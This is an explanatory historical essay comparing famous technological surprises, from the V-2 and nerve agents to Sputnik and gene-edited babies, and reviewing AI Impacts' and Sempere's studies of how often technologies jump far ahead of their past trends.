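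Fear is a reason to take precautions, but it does not make the feared weapon any more likely. Leo Szilard could reasonably urge Roosevelt to act in 1939 even if he thought a German bomb improbable, given what Hitler would have done with one. The mistake is to treat the precaution as evidence of the threat, as happened by 1944, when the size of the American effort itself seemed to show how close the race was. How readily a government should act on a doubtful warning depends on the consequences of acting and whether it can check the warning first. The Air Force could tolerate 111 false alerts because each one led only to laboratory tests and a few more flights. Invading a country to find out whether a warning is true has far more serious consequences.

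## Which other technologies came as a surprise, and was secrecy the reason?

In June 1943 British ministers had to decide whether to send several hundred bombers to Peenemünde, a research station on Germany's Baltic coast, to destroy a rocket that the prime minister's scientific adviser believed was a hoax. The rocket, later known as the V-2, is one of nine famous surprises worth comparing with the atomic bomb. For each, it helps to ask what was new, how long it stayed hidden, how many people knew about it, what signs outsiders could have seen and who was surprised.

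### A rocket too heavy to believe in

The German army began working on long-range rockets around 1930, partly because the Treaty of Versailles restricted its artillery. Walter Dornberger, an artillery officer, led the work and recruited a young engineer, Wernher von Braun. In 1936 they settled on a missile that would carry a one-ton warhead about 170 miles, and it first flew as planned on 3 October 1942.

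In November 1939 an anonymous informant sent the British naval attaché in Oslo a report that mentioned both German rocket experiments and Peenemünde. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, some officials suspected that somebody had briefed the informant to deceive them, because one man seemed unlikely to know about so many fields. Much of the report turned out to be accurate, but Britain heard almost nothing more about rockets until late 1942, when agents began to report trials on the Baltic.

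In April 1943 the British government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to investigate reports of German rockets. In June, reconnaissance photographs of Peenemünde showed what looked like rockets about 38 feet long, and British experts tried to estimate their weight. They tended to assume that the rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, so Sandys reported a weight of 60 to 100 tons and a warhead with two to eight tons of explosive. The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen instead, and weighed just under 13 tons when fuelled.

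The idea of liquid-fuelled rockets was already public. The American Robert Goddard had launched one in 1926 and published a paper on the subject ten years later. One German prisoner even named alcohol as the fuel, but his interrogators had little reason to believe him over the others. Hunt's *Lost In Space* describes a prisoner with a good record on other technical matters who told them of a rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons.

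The scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, put the sceptical case to ministers on 29 June. He could not believe that Germany would spend so much effort on such an unwieldy weapon. He suspected that the rockets lying uncamouflaged at Peenemünde were decoys to hide something real, possibly a flying bomb. Germany was developing one there, the V-1. Cherwell's doubts were reasonable for a 60-ton rocket but, like Heisenberg at Farm Hall, he was relying on a figure that was several times too large.

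Sandys replied that it would be absurd to stage a hoax whose most likely result was a heavy raid on a valuable research station. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, agreed that the rocket was real. The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943), dated three days before the meeting, puts the rocket's existence "beyond doubt of 'planting'" but gives its weight as 40 to 80 tons, three to six times the true figure.

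Ministers chose to bomb Peenemünde. They did not have to settle the dispute first, because the site was worth attacking whoever was right. On the night of 17 August, 597 aircraft set out and 40 failed to return. The raid killed 735 people. Hunt reports that Bomber Command thought it had delayed the rocket by four to six months, while Dornberger put the delay at four to six weeks.

The inflated weight estimate also did harm. Officials calculated that one ten-ton warhead an hour for thirty days could in theory kill 108,000 people in London, or 150 per rocket. The roughly 1,100 V-2s that reached England killed about 2,750 people, or two or three each. Aircrews also spent months searching for and bombing giant launchers, since a rocket that heavy seemed to need one. Crews moved the real V-2 by trailer and could launch it from a small concrete slab or any firm ground.

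Secrecy cannot explain the second surprise, the V-2 attacks of September 1944. Allied troops had overrun the launch sites in northern France, and on 7 September Sandys announced that the Battle of London was over. The first V-2s landed the next day, and the government attributed the explosions to gas leaks. Five weeks earlier, the Joint Intelligence Committee had warned that Germany might have about a thousand of the rockets and that nothing physical prevented it from firing them. The crews were launching from The Hague, about 200 miles from London. *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (Sandys, 1943) had called a range of 200 miles or more "by no means impossible".

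Goodchild (2013) warns in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence* that the history of wartime scientific intelligence has relied almost entirely on Jones's memories. Stories in which Jones sees the truth and Cherwell obstructs him therefore deserve some caution, though the June 1943 report confirms that Jones's side believed in the rocket at the time.

### Germany's nerve agents

The Allies argued about the rocket for eighteen months but hardly discussed the nerve agents. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered the first of them, tabun, in December 1936 while looking for insecticides. The German army saw its military potential at once, ordered a factory in 1939 and had it running in 1942 (von Hippel 2022). The factory was at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland. The 45 Aid Society, a charity for child survivors of the Holocaust, records that its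 prisoners were Poles, Jews and captured Soviet soldiers, housed in two camps. These prisoners had good reason to betray the secret, but they had no way of reaching the Allies.

Rumours of German nerve agents reached the United States despite the secrecy. *Nerve Gas* (1942), an item in the War Department bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*, relayed unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "nerve gas" in Russia. The army's chemical service commented that American chemists knew of no practicable agent of this kind, but that it would keep investigating because the rumours were so persistent. Germany did have such an agent, though it never used one in battle. The American chemists' ignorance was weak evidence against the rumour, because they could list only compounds that chemists had told each other about.

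*Weapons of Fear*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves*, describes a later and better report. British army intelligence in North Africa interrogated a German officer with personal knowledge of the programme and sent home a detailed account. British officials took no action, although they were developing a weaker agent of their own. The Allies identified the German agents only in April 1945, when they tested captured shells. By then the Soviet army had taken the factory at Dyhernfurth almost intact.

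German leaders made the opposite mistake about the Allies. Otto Ambros, who had built the factory for IG Farben, met Hitler on 15 May 1943. In testimony printed by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Ambros recalled Hitler claiming that Germany had a monopoly of tabun. Ambros said he replied that scientists had written about tabun as early as 1902, that sarin, the second agent, was patented, and that he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad. He was on trial when he testified and had an interest in appearing as a voice of restraint, so his account may flatter him.

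Von Hippel suggests that Ambros had also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on related chemistry. If so, he inferred a secret weapon from missing papers, as Flerov had, but he was wrong. American censors were holding back papers on the insecticide DDT, which the Germans already knew about, and the United States had no tabun. A gap in the literature shows that somebody wants to hide something, but an outsider has to guess what. In this case the mistake may have helped deter Hitler from using tabun, because it gave him a reason to fear retaliation in kind.

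### The stealth fighter in the toy shop

In the 1970s, American engineers wanted an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echo. Engineers at Lockheed realised that if they built an aircraft from flat panels, they could calculate its echo and angle the panels so that most of the waves bounced away from the receiver. Part of the mathematics came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who had published it in Moscow in 1962. The US Air Force had his work translated in 1971. Soviet readers had the theory years before the Americans used it, so what was new was the decision to build a barely stable aircraft around it.

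The first stealth test aircraft flew in December 1977. In August 1980, during an election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States had learned to make aircraft that existing radar could not reliably track. The technology's existence was now public, but the F-117, which used it, remained secret. The first F-117 squadron was ready in 1983 and flew at night from a remote base in Nevada. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the plane until November 1988.

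Thousands of people worked on the F-117 stealth fighter, and outsiders knew roughly what to expect. When one crashed in California in 1986, armed guards sealed off the hillside, so reporters could tell that the wreck was unusual. That year an American toy company began selling a model kit of a supposed "F-19" stealth fighter, and a congressman complained that shops were selling a model of an aircraft he was not allowed to see. Hobbyists had worked out that the aircraft existed, but they got its shape completely wrong. The model had smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat facets.

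Knowing the F-117's shape mattered less than being able to defend against it. When F-117s bombed Baghdad in January 1991, Iraqi officers had been able to read about the aircraft in magazines for two years, but they still failed to shoot one down. This fits Michael Handel's theory that such an advantage lasts as long as the enemy lacks a countermeasure.

### What the defectors knew

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Within about a year it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines but secretly worked on biological weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed more than 30,000 people, which would be about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Historians treat his figures with some caution but don't doubt that the programme was very large.

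Americans worried about Soviet germ weapons when the threat was smaller than it later became. Lehman (2016), in *“Sputnik-like” Events*, recalls that Soviet successes in space made reports of other Soviet technology more believable, including a huge biological programme, and that officials feared a "bug gap". Soviet microbiology was weak at the time because Stalin's purges and the official rejection of genetics had damaged it. The major modernisation of the Soviet programme came later, when the fear had faded.

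In April 1979 anthrax began killing people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 died. Moscow blamed tainted meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military plant. Western scientists were divided, and several respected ones found the meat story plausible. The American government had also damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviets of spreading a toxic "yellow rain" in south-east Asia. Biologists later identified many samples of it as bee droppings. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later an American-led team showed that the victims had been living and working along a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

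Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had assumed. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. The secret had lasted sixteen years when Pasechnik defected, although tens of thousands of people knew some part of it.

The Americans had detected the first Soviet atomic test without any informant, but a germ-weapons programme produced no similar evidence. From above, a laboratory that works on weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, and it releases nothing for an aeroplane to collect unless there is an accident. There was such an accident at Sverdlovsk, and even then a plausible cover story held for thirteen years.

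### Mathematicians inside and outside GCHQ

Before the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send a secret message first had to share a key with the recipient. James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret 1970 paper that this was unnecessary. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one secret for unlocking them. Ellis could not find a mathematical function that would make this work.

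Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, found one in 1973. He remembered that it took him about half an hour in his lodgings, where security rules forbade him to write it down. A small example, slightly different from his version, shows the principle. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33, and publishes 33 along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

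The secret number is 7. It works because 3 times 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and you get 20 by subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results (2 times 10). An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can also find the 7. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to split the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

GCHQ shared the idea with its American counterpart but did little with it, because it was slow on the computers of the day. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, researchers in California, published the general idea along with a practical way for strangers to agree on a key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rediscovered essentially what Cocks had found. GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

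GCHQ's secrecy therefore hid the technique for only about four years, though it hid who had invented it first for a quarter of a century. The invention required only an idea, which outsiders also had. If it had required a uranium mine or a wind tunnel, outsiders might have taken longer. They also had no sign of GCHQ's work to look for. There was no factory or purchase of materials, and no gap appeared in the journals because civilian mathematicians had hardly begun to write on the subject.

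### Five years of disbelief

In 1901, Wilbur Wright guessed that powered flight was fifty years away. Two years later, on 17 December 1903, he and his brother Orville, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane. The longest lasted 59 seconds. A Virginia newspaper printed the news the next morning but got most of the details wrong.

The brothers moved to a pasture outside Dayton, where passengers on the adjacent tram line saw them fly. They invited reporters in May 1904, but the demonstration failed because of the wind and then the engine, and the reporters did not come back. The first accurate eyewitness account came out in January 1905 in *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, a magazine for beekeepers, whose publisher had driven over to watch. On 5 October that year, Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39 minutes.

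The Wright brothers then stopped flying for more than two and a half years because they feared that rivals would copy the machine before a government had agreed to buy it. They wanted a contract before giving a demonstration, but most governments wanted to see the machine fly first. The US Army had already turned them down without seeing an aeroplane.

In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the Wright brothers' reported flights, mainly because it thought American reporters would surely have found out about them. As with the missing rumours of a Soviet graphite reactor, the lack of news was weak evidence unless reporters were likely to notice the flights and print the story. A Dayton editor later admitted that people had come into the office to ask why the paper carried nothing, and that his staff had simply been dumb. The magazine wrote to witnesses and changed its mind within the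 year.

European aviators took longer. In November 1906 they celebrated the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont for a flight of 220 metres near Paris, although Wilbur had flown more than 170 times as far a year earlier. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew in public at a racecourse near Le Mans. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but he banked and turned with a control that no European machine had. French critics who had called the brothers bluffers apologised.

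The Wrights kept secrets, especially after 1905. But dozens of people had seen them fly, their patent came out in May 1906, and anyone who doubted them could have gone to Dayton to ask about the flights.

### Dolly and the edited twins

Dolly the sheep was born at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, on 5 July 1996. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues had made her by placing the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell in an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Many biologists had thought this impossible in mammals, and two had said so in print in 1984. The institute kept quiet about her birth for seven months while it prepared a patent application and a paper in *Nature*, and a British newspaper broke the story a few days before the paper came out.

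The same group had given a public sign in March 1996, when it reported in *Nature* that it had cloned two lambs, Megan and Morag, from embryo cells grown in the laboratory. A specialist could have seen that adult cells were the next thing to try, but not that they would work. When the team tried them, it got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. If that success rate is taken literally, a competent team with 100 eggs would have failed about 70 per cent of the time. Earlier failures were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed that cloning from adult cells was impossible.

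Creating the gene-edited babies required almost no new science. In November 2018 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the registration of a Chinese clinical trial and reported that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was trying to create children with altered genes. Within hours, He Jiankui announced that twin girls had already been born from embryos in which he had changed a gene to try to protect the children from HIV.

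Researchers had been editing human embryos in dishes since 2015, and international meetings had discussed when, if ever, anyone should start a pregnancy with one. Specialists did not expect anyone to go ahead, but He Jiankui began recruiting couples in 2017 and kept the work from the public for well over a year. His group, the parents and several scientists in the United States knew. At least one of those scientists, a Nobel laureate, objected in private emails, but nobody raised a public alarm. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019. As with the Soviet missiles in Cuba, outsiders knew about the capability but misjudged someone's willingness to use it.

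### The satellite that Moscow announced

Sputnik is the hardest of these cases to blame on secrecy. In the summer of 1955 the United States and then the Soviet Union said they planned to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme due to start in 1957. The Soviet Union hid the launch date, the rocket and the name of its chief designer, but a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs told its readers which frequencies to listen on.

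Lehman notes that experts expected the Sputnik launch and that a small radio transmitter in orbit had no immediate military use. The public was shocked on 4 October 1957 because Americans had expected their own country to be first. Langan Riekhof and Lin similarly write that nobody thought a satellite was impossible, but people assumed the Soviet Union was backward. The US government had publicized its Navy rocket, Vanguard, without preparing the public for the possibility of coming second. It had been so sure of Vanguard that it told a rival Army team to stop work.

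Officials had just congratulated the Soviets on Sputnik, and they then made things worse by belittling it. A second Sputnik carried a dog into orbit on 3 November. On 6 December Vanguard exploded on its launch pad, and viewers could watch it on television. The Army team, whose leading engineer was now von Braun, had quietly kept its own hardware ready, and it launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958. The satellite weighed 31 pounds, compared with more than 1,100 for the second Sputnik.

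The shock had some basis, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was an intercontinental missile. It could travel between the two countries in about half an hour, while a bomber needed most of a day. But the Soviets had announced the missile test in August, and that news caused much less alarm. An analyst who knew everything about rockets would have foreseen the satellite but might still have failed to foresee the panic. A 1946 study for the US Air Force did predict that the first satellite would have an effect on the world comparable to that of the atomic bomb.

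In February 1958 the Defense Department responded to Sputnik by founding the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to run ambitious projects that the rival armed services had been fighting over or neglecting. Congress also created NASA and paid for science education, and by Lehman's figures the National Science Foundation's budget rose by 271 per cent in one year. One of ARPA's aims has always been to spare the United States another technological surprise, partly by making sure that Americans develop new technologies first.

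ARPA was a curious response to Sputnik, because American engineers had not been far behind. In September 1956 an Army rocket had flown more than 3,000 miles with an inert top stage, and with a live one it might have put something into orbit a year before Sputnik. The failures were in choosing between rockets and in telling the public what to expect. ARPA could help with choosing rockets but could do little about public expectations. Lehman argues that a country needs a standing reserve of technical talent and the freedom to try several approaches at once. His chapter comes from a nuclear weapons laboratory, which stands to gain from that advice, but the Army's spare rocket supports his argument.

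### Size, owners and secrets

The nine cases are famous surprises, hand-picked because they differ from one another, so their proportions can't be used to estimate how often secrecy causes surprises in general. In the table, "time hidden" is the period from the first firm plan or success until the surprised party had solid knowledge of it.

| Case and what was new | Time hidden | Who knew | Signs beforehand | Who was surprised | Main reason |
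|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2: a long-range liquid-fuelled missile | 7 years (1936–43) | Thousands of staff | Oslo report, agents, photographs | British ministers and advisers | Experts assumed the wrong fuel |
| Nerve agents: far deadlier chemical weapons | 8 years (1936–45) | Chemists, officers and factory staff | Rumours in 1942, then an interrogation | Allied governments | Secrecy |
| Stealth: aircraft that radar could barely detect | 11 years (1977–88) | Thousands | Official announcement in 1980, a crash, rumours | The public, by its shape | Secrecy |
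| Soviet biological weapons: the scale of the effort | 16 years (1973–89) | Tens of thousands | Sverdlovsk outbreak | Western governments and scientists | Secrecy |
| Public-key cryptography: secret messages without a shared key | 6 years from idea to reinvention, nearly 28 to disclosure | A small circle in two agencies | None in public | The public in 1997, by who came first | Secrecy |
| Wright brothers: controlled powered flight | Under 5 years (1903–08) | Dozens of witnesses | Press reports, a patent | Newspapers and European aviators | Disbelief |
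| Dolly: a mammal cloned from an adult cell | 7 months (1996–97) | A small team | Lambs cloned from embryo cells | Biologists and the public | New science |
| Edited babies: the decision to go ahead | Over a year (2017–18) | One group, the parents, a few foreign scientists | Embryo experiments from 2015 | Scientists and regulators | Secrecy |
| Sputnik: a satellite in orbit | Only the date and rocket | The plan was public | Announcements from 1955 | The public and politicians | Inattention |

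By this count, secrecy was the main reason for the surprise in five of the nine cases. The signs of the Wrights' airplane and Sputnik were public, but people ignored or disbelieved them. The signs of the V-2 were mostly secret, but they reached the people who needed them, and the experts misread them. The count falls to four if we blame complacent Allied chemists for the surprise of the nerve agents, which is defensible. Seven cases had some public signs, though these are easy to recognise in hindsight.

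Who owns a technology seems to matter more than the size of the programme in determining how long it stays secret. The four big military programmes stayed hidden for between seven and sixteen years, even though more people could have talked, while the Wrights, Dolly and the edited babies all became public in under five. The big programmes belonged to governments that could punish talkers, whereas the people behind the small ones wanted fame, patents or customers, and eventually had to go public to get them. GCHQ's cryptography was a tiny government project, and it stayed secret for longer than any of the others. The Manhattan Project was bigger than any of them but stayed secret from the public for only three years, because the government used the bomb as soon as it had one.

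The selection also distorts the durations. A programme that is still secret cannot appear in the table, so the true range must extend beyond sixteen years or even twenty-eight. Small government projects are probably the most under-represented, since they leave the least evidence for a defector or historian to find.

A project's size seems to affect how soon outsiders get a first clue. The Oslo report mentioned rocket experiments three years after the V-2 was specified, and rumours of a nerve gas were circulating within six years of Schrader's discovery. The Pentagon spoke of stealth less than three years after the first flight, and the deaths at Sverdlovsk came about six years after Biopreparat was founded. GCHQ's work produced no first clue. In the other cases, outsiders took another four to ten years to learn what they were dealing with, except for the nerve agents, which took three.

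## How often does a technology advance far ahead of its past trend?

A list of famous surprises can't show how often technologies leap ahead, because historians pick out the leaps and pass over the years of steady progress. Katja Grace, who wrote the study of Szilard for MIRI, and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, tried to count the leaps. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends (37 by one of the project's own counts) in 21 subjects, including explosives, bridges, ships and syphilis. The team hoped to learn whether progress in AI would be smooth, but only two of the trends come from AI.

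### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers measured each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate, so that they could compare technologies as different as bridges and bombs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example. A measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. If the measure grows by a steady percentage, the researchers count doublings instead of units. Because they subtract the time that has passed, a record that only makes up for a century without progress doesn't count as a jump.

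They noted every jump of more than ten years ahead of the trend and called it large if it was a hundred years or more. But a new record can lie far above the best-fitting line just because the earlier records were too few or scattered to draw the line with much confidence. A researcher therefore also judged whether each earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a definite break with it, and if it was, they called the jump robust. In 1943, for example, explosive-driven argon flashes were about a thousand years ahead of the trend in brightness, but this jump was not called robust because the earlier data were too sparse.

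The team found 63 events that put some measure more than ten years ahead of its past trend. Ten were robust jumps of over a century. Five more were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the British jet Fairey Delta 2, pellets that scientists shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear to judge. The table lists the ten large robust jumps.

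| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | About 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | About 230 |
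| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 140 |

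A pyramid was the greatest leap in history by this measure. The figure of 8,500 years is not very reliable, though, because the earlier trend consists of a handful of prehistoric structures, the tallest 13 metres high.

The researchers were also looking for jumps. They started from about ninety suggestions, and Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a large robust jump, and AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit for technological trends in general. That limit depends on whether one counts trends or subjects, since one subject can have several trends. The pyramid broke three separate records for height, and the Great Eastern broke two for size. Counting subjects gives nine out of 21, or 43 per cent.

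Large jumps look much rarer when counted per year. On average, a trend had one large robust jump per thousand years, and such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of total progress. Nine of the ten events fell between 1858 and 1987, perhaps partly because older records are too poor to show a jump.

Jumps were also far more common in the features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people want the product for. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, the 16 product features had an average of 4.6 jumps of more than ten years of progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. This makes sense, since a builder can push one feature to an extreme by giving up others, and the result doesn't have to make money.

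### Seven thousand years of explosives

Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, which AI Impacts dates to about the year 800, had about half the power of the same weight of TNT. The best chemical explosive before the atomic bomb, from 1942, had 1.85 times the power of TNT. Power per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,142 years, or about once every 605 years. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, had 4,500 times the power of its weight in TNT, or some 2,400 times that of the 1942 explosive. That increase is a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts rounds this to 7,000.

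Grace (2015) got about 6,000 years in an earlier version of this calculation. The exact figure matters little, because it depends on how the trend line is drawn through a few old explosives. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* tried other lines, including one that ignores early gunpowder, and always got more than three thousand years. If explosive power is assumed to have risen by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the same data put the bomb about 3.8 million years ahead. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's lead, because its weight includes the casing and machinery, while the weights of the older explosives don't.

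In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) argues that the power of explosives jumped because engineers moved from chemical energy to nuclear energy, with no natural source of energy in between. She rejects critical mass as the explanation. A lump of uranium does almost nothing until it is big enough to explode, but this threshold applies to a single bomb and doesn't explain how bombs improved over time. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions. She adds that even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually from the discovery of fission to 1945, explosives would still have gained about a thousand years of progress every year.

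The size of the jump was therefore the easiest part to foresee. A physicist could use Meitner and Frisch's figure for the energy of a single fission to estimate how much more energy a kilogram of uranium contained than a kilogram of TNT, which a thousand years of data on explosives could not have shown.

The bomb made no such leap in explosive power per dollar. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

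| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional plutonium bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, with the whole cost of the project | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

These figures are rough. The cost of an additional bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb cost about $25 million. The 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, so they understate the cost of conventional bombs. The average for the first nine bombs is probably too low, because AI Impacts treated Brookings' $20 billion as 2014 dollars when Brookings had stated it in 1996 dollars. With the $26 billion that AI Impacts quotes from another source, the average is $144,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. The Hiroshima bomb was also expensive for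 its yield. Ord puts its uranium at $97 million and its yield at 13 kilotons, which works out to about $100,000 per ton in 2014 dollars.

In 1945, nuclear bombs were no cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power, and may have been more expensive. AI Impacts has too few earlier prices to draw a trend, so it can't say how many years of past progress the change represents. If the estimate for 2013 is roughly right, the cost of nuclear explosive power fell about fortyfold after the first bombs.

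### A missile that had to be fast

Until 1957, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted aircraft. The fastest aircraft able to make the crossing in 1945, the Lockheed Constellation, averaged 288 knots, and the record had recently been rising by about 18 knots a year. The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, travelled at about 10,000 knots. At the earlier rate, that gain of 9,700 knots would have taken nearly 540 years instead of twelve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the jump at about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at least 100 years whatever the missile's exact speed.

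AI Impacts can be so confident because a missile needs high speed to cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its launch speed determines how far it can go. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest possible range is the square of the launch speed divided by the acceleration of gravity. The shortest transatlantic flight is about 1,600 miles, which requires a launch speed of about 9,800 knots, or 6,900 knots along the ground. The first missile to cross therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast as the Constellation.

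Rockets had been faster than aircraft for years. By the same formula, the V-2's range of 200 miles in 1944 required about 2,400 knots along the ground, eight times the Constellation's speed, but the V-2 didn't count towards the Atlantic record because it couldn't cross the Atlantic. The record therefore covered only aeroplanes, but anyone who followed the range and speed of rockets could have predicted a huge jump as soon as one reached the other side. Aeroplanes had overtaken ocean liners in the same way with the first non-stop flight in 1919, after sixteen years in which they got faster but could not fly far enough.

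### A superconductor beyond the accepted limit

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, which physicists discovered in 1911, worked below about 4 kelvin, or four degrees above absolute zero. By 1986 they had raised the record to 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 140 years.

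Here no faster-growing trend was catching up with the old one. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, physicists understood the best theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. The material that broke this limit in 1986 was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but it was a warning sign because it showed that the limit was wrong and that ceramics were worth trying. A physicist who knew about it would have had good reason to expect more records, while someone who only extended the trend line would not have expected another 58-kelvin rise until the twenty-second century.

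Grace and her colleagues noticed that jumps often accompany a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of their trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. They call this a quick observation that someone should check, and superconductors show why forecasters should be careful with it. Between 1986 and 1993, the record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure rose from 35 to 133 kelvin, or 14 kelvin a year. At that rate, it would have reached room temperature by about 2005. The record instead stayed at 133 kelvin until 2026, when a group in Texas raised it to 151, according to Sabine's Newsletter. That is 18 kelvin in 33 years, or about half a kelvin a year, close to the rate before the jump.

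### A ship ahead of an impossible trend

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the Great Eastern in 1858. It was 211 metres long and had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, because AI Impacts had no long record of ships in general. Assuming an exponential trend, the paper puts the Great Eastern 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

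The same page also fits a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date. One divided by the cube of each record-breaking warship's tonnage falls over time in nearly a straight line, which would reach zero, meaning infinite tonnage, in about 1869. This curve predicts a ship of any size by 1869, so nothing that Brunel launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. For weight, the limit is 13 years.

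The hyperbola seems to describe the growth of warships better than the usual trend does. The navy's tonnage made eleven jumps of more than ten years on the usual trend and none on the hyperbola. But the hyperbola was useless as a forecast. It predicted a ship of infinite size in 1869, and no one built a ship longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. The Great Eastern was far ahead of her time on any sensible view, but neither the 11-year figure nor the 400-year figure measures how far, because the first comes from a curve that was about to fail and the second from one that had been failing for some time.

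*Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, gives about 40 years. Sempere used length and counted the years until another ship surpassed it, which is a different calculation. Length also makes the ship look less extraordinary than volume does, because a ship 1.8 times as long as another of the same shape has about six times the volume.

Brunel had iron hulls and other new methods, but AI Impacts suspects that poor business sense also contributed to the ship's size. The ship took in $120,000 on her first trip to America, when her owners had expected $700,000. The technology to build a ship that large existed before there was any good reason to build one, so the date depended largely on when someone would make such an unwise investment.

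### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Estimating how common jumps are among technologies in general requires a sample chosen without regard to whether the technologies jumped. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* attempts this with 50 entries from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the whole list. The big ones include aviation, nuclear weapons, printing, radar and the transistor. The telephone, photography and the condom are among those he thought probably had none.

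Sempere's standard for "big" was looser than AI Impacts' for "large and robust". He assumed that a third of his 12 cases would pass the stricter test, which leaves four out of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounds to about 10 per cent. Excluding printing, the big jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He therefore gives a technology that will make such a jump at some point about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. Since only about a tenth of technologies ever make one, the chance for a technology we know nothing about is 0.1 per cent a year.

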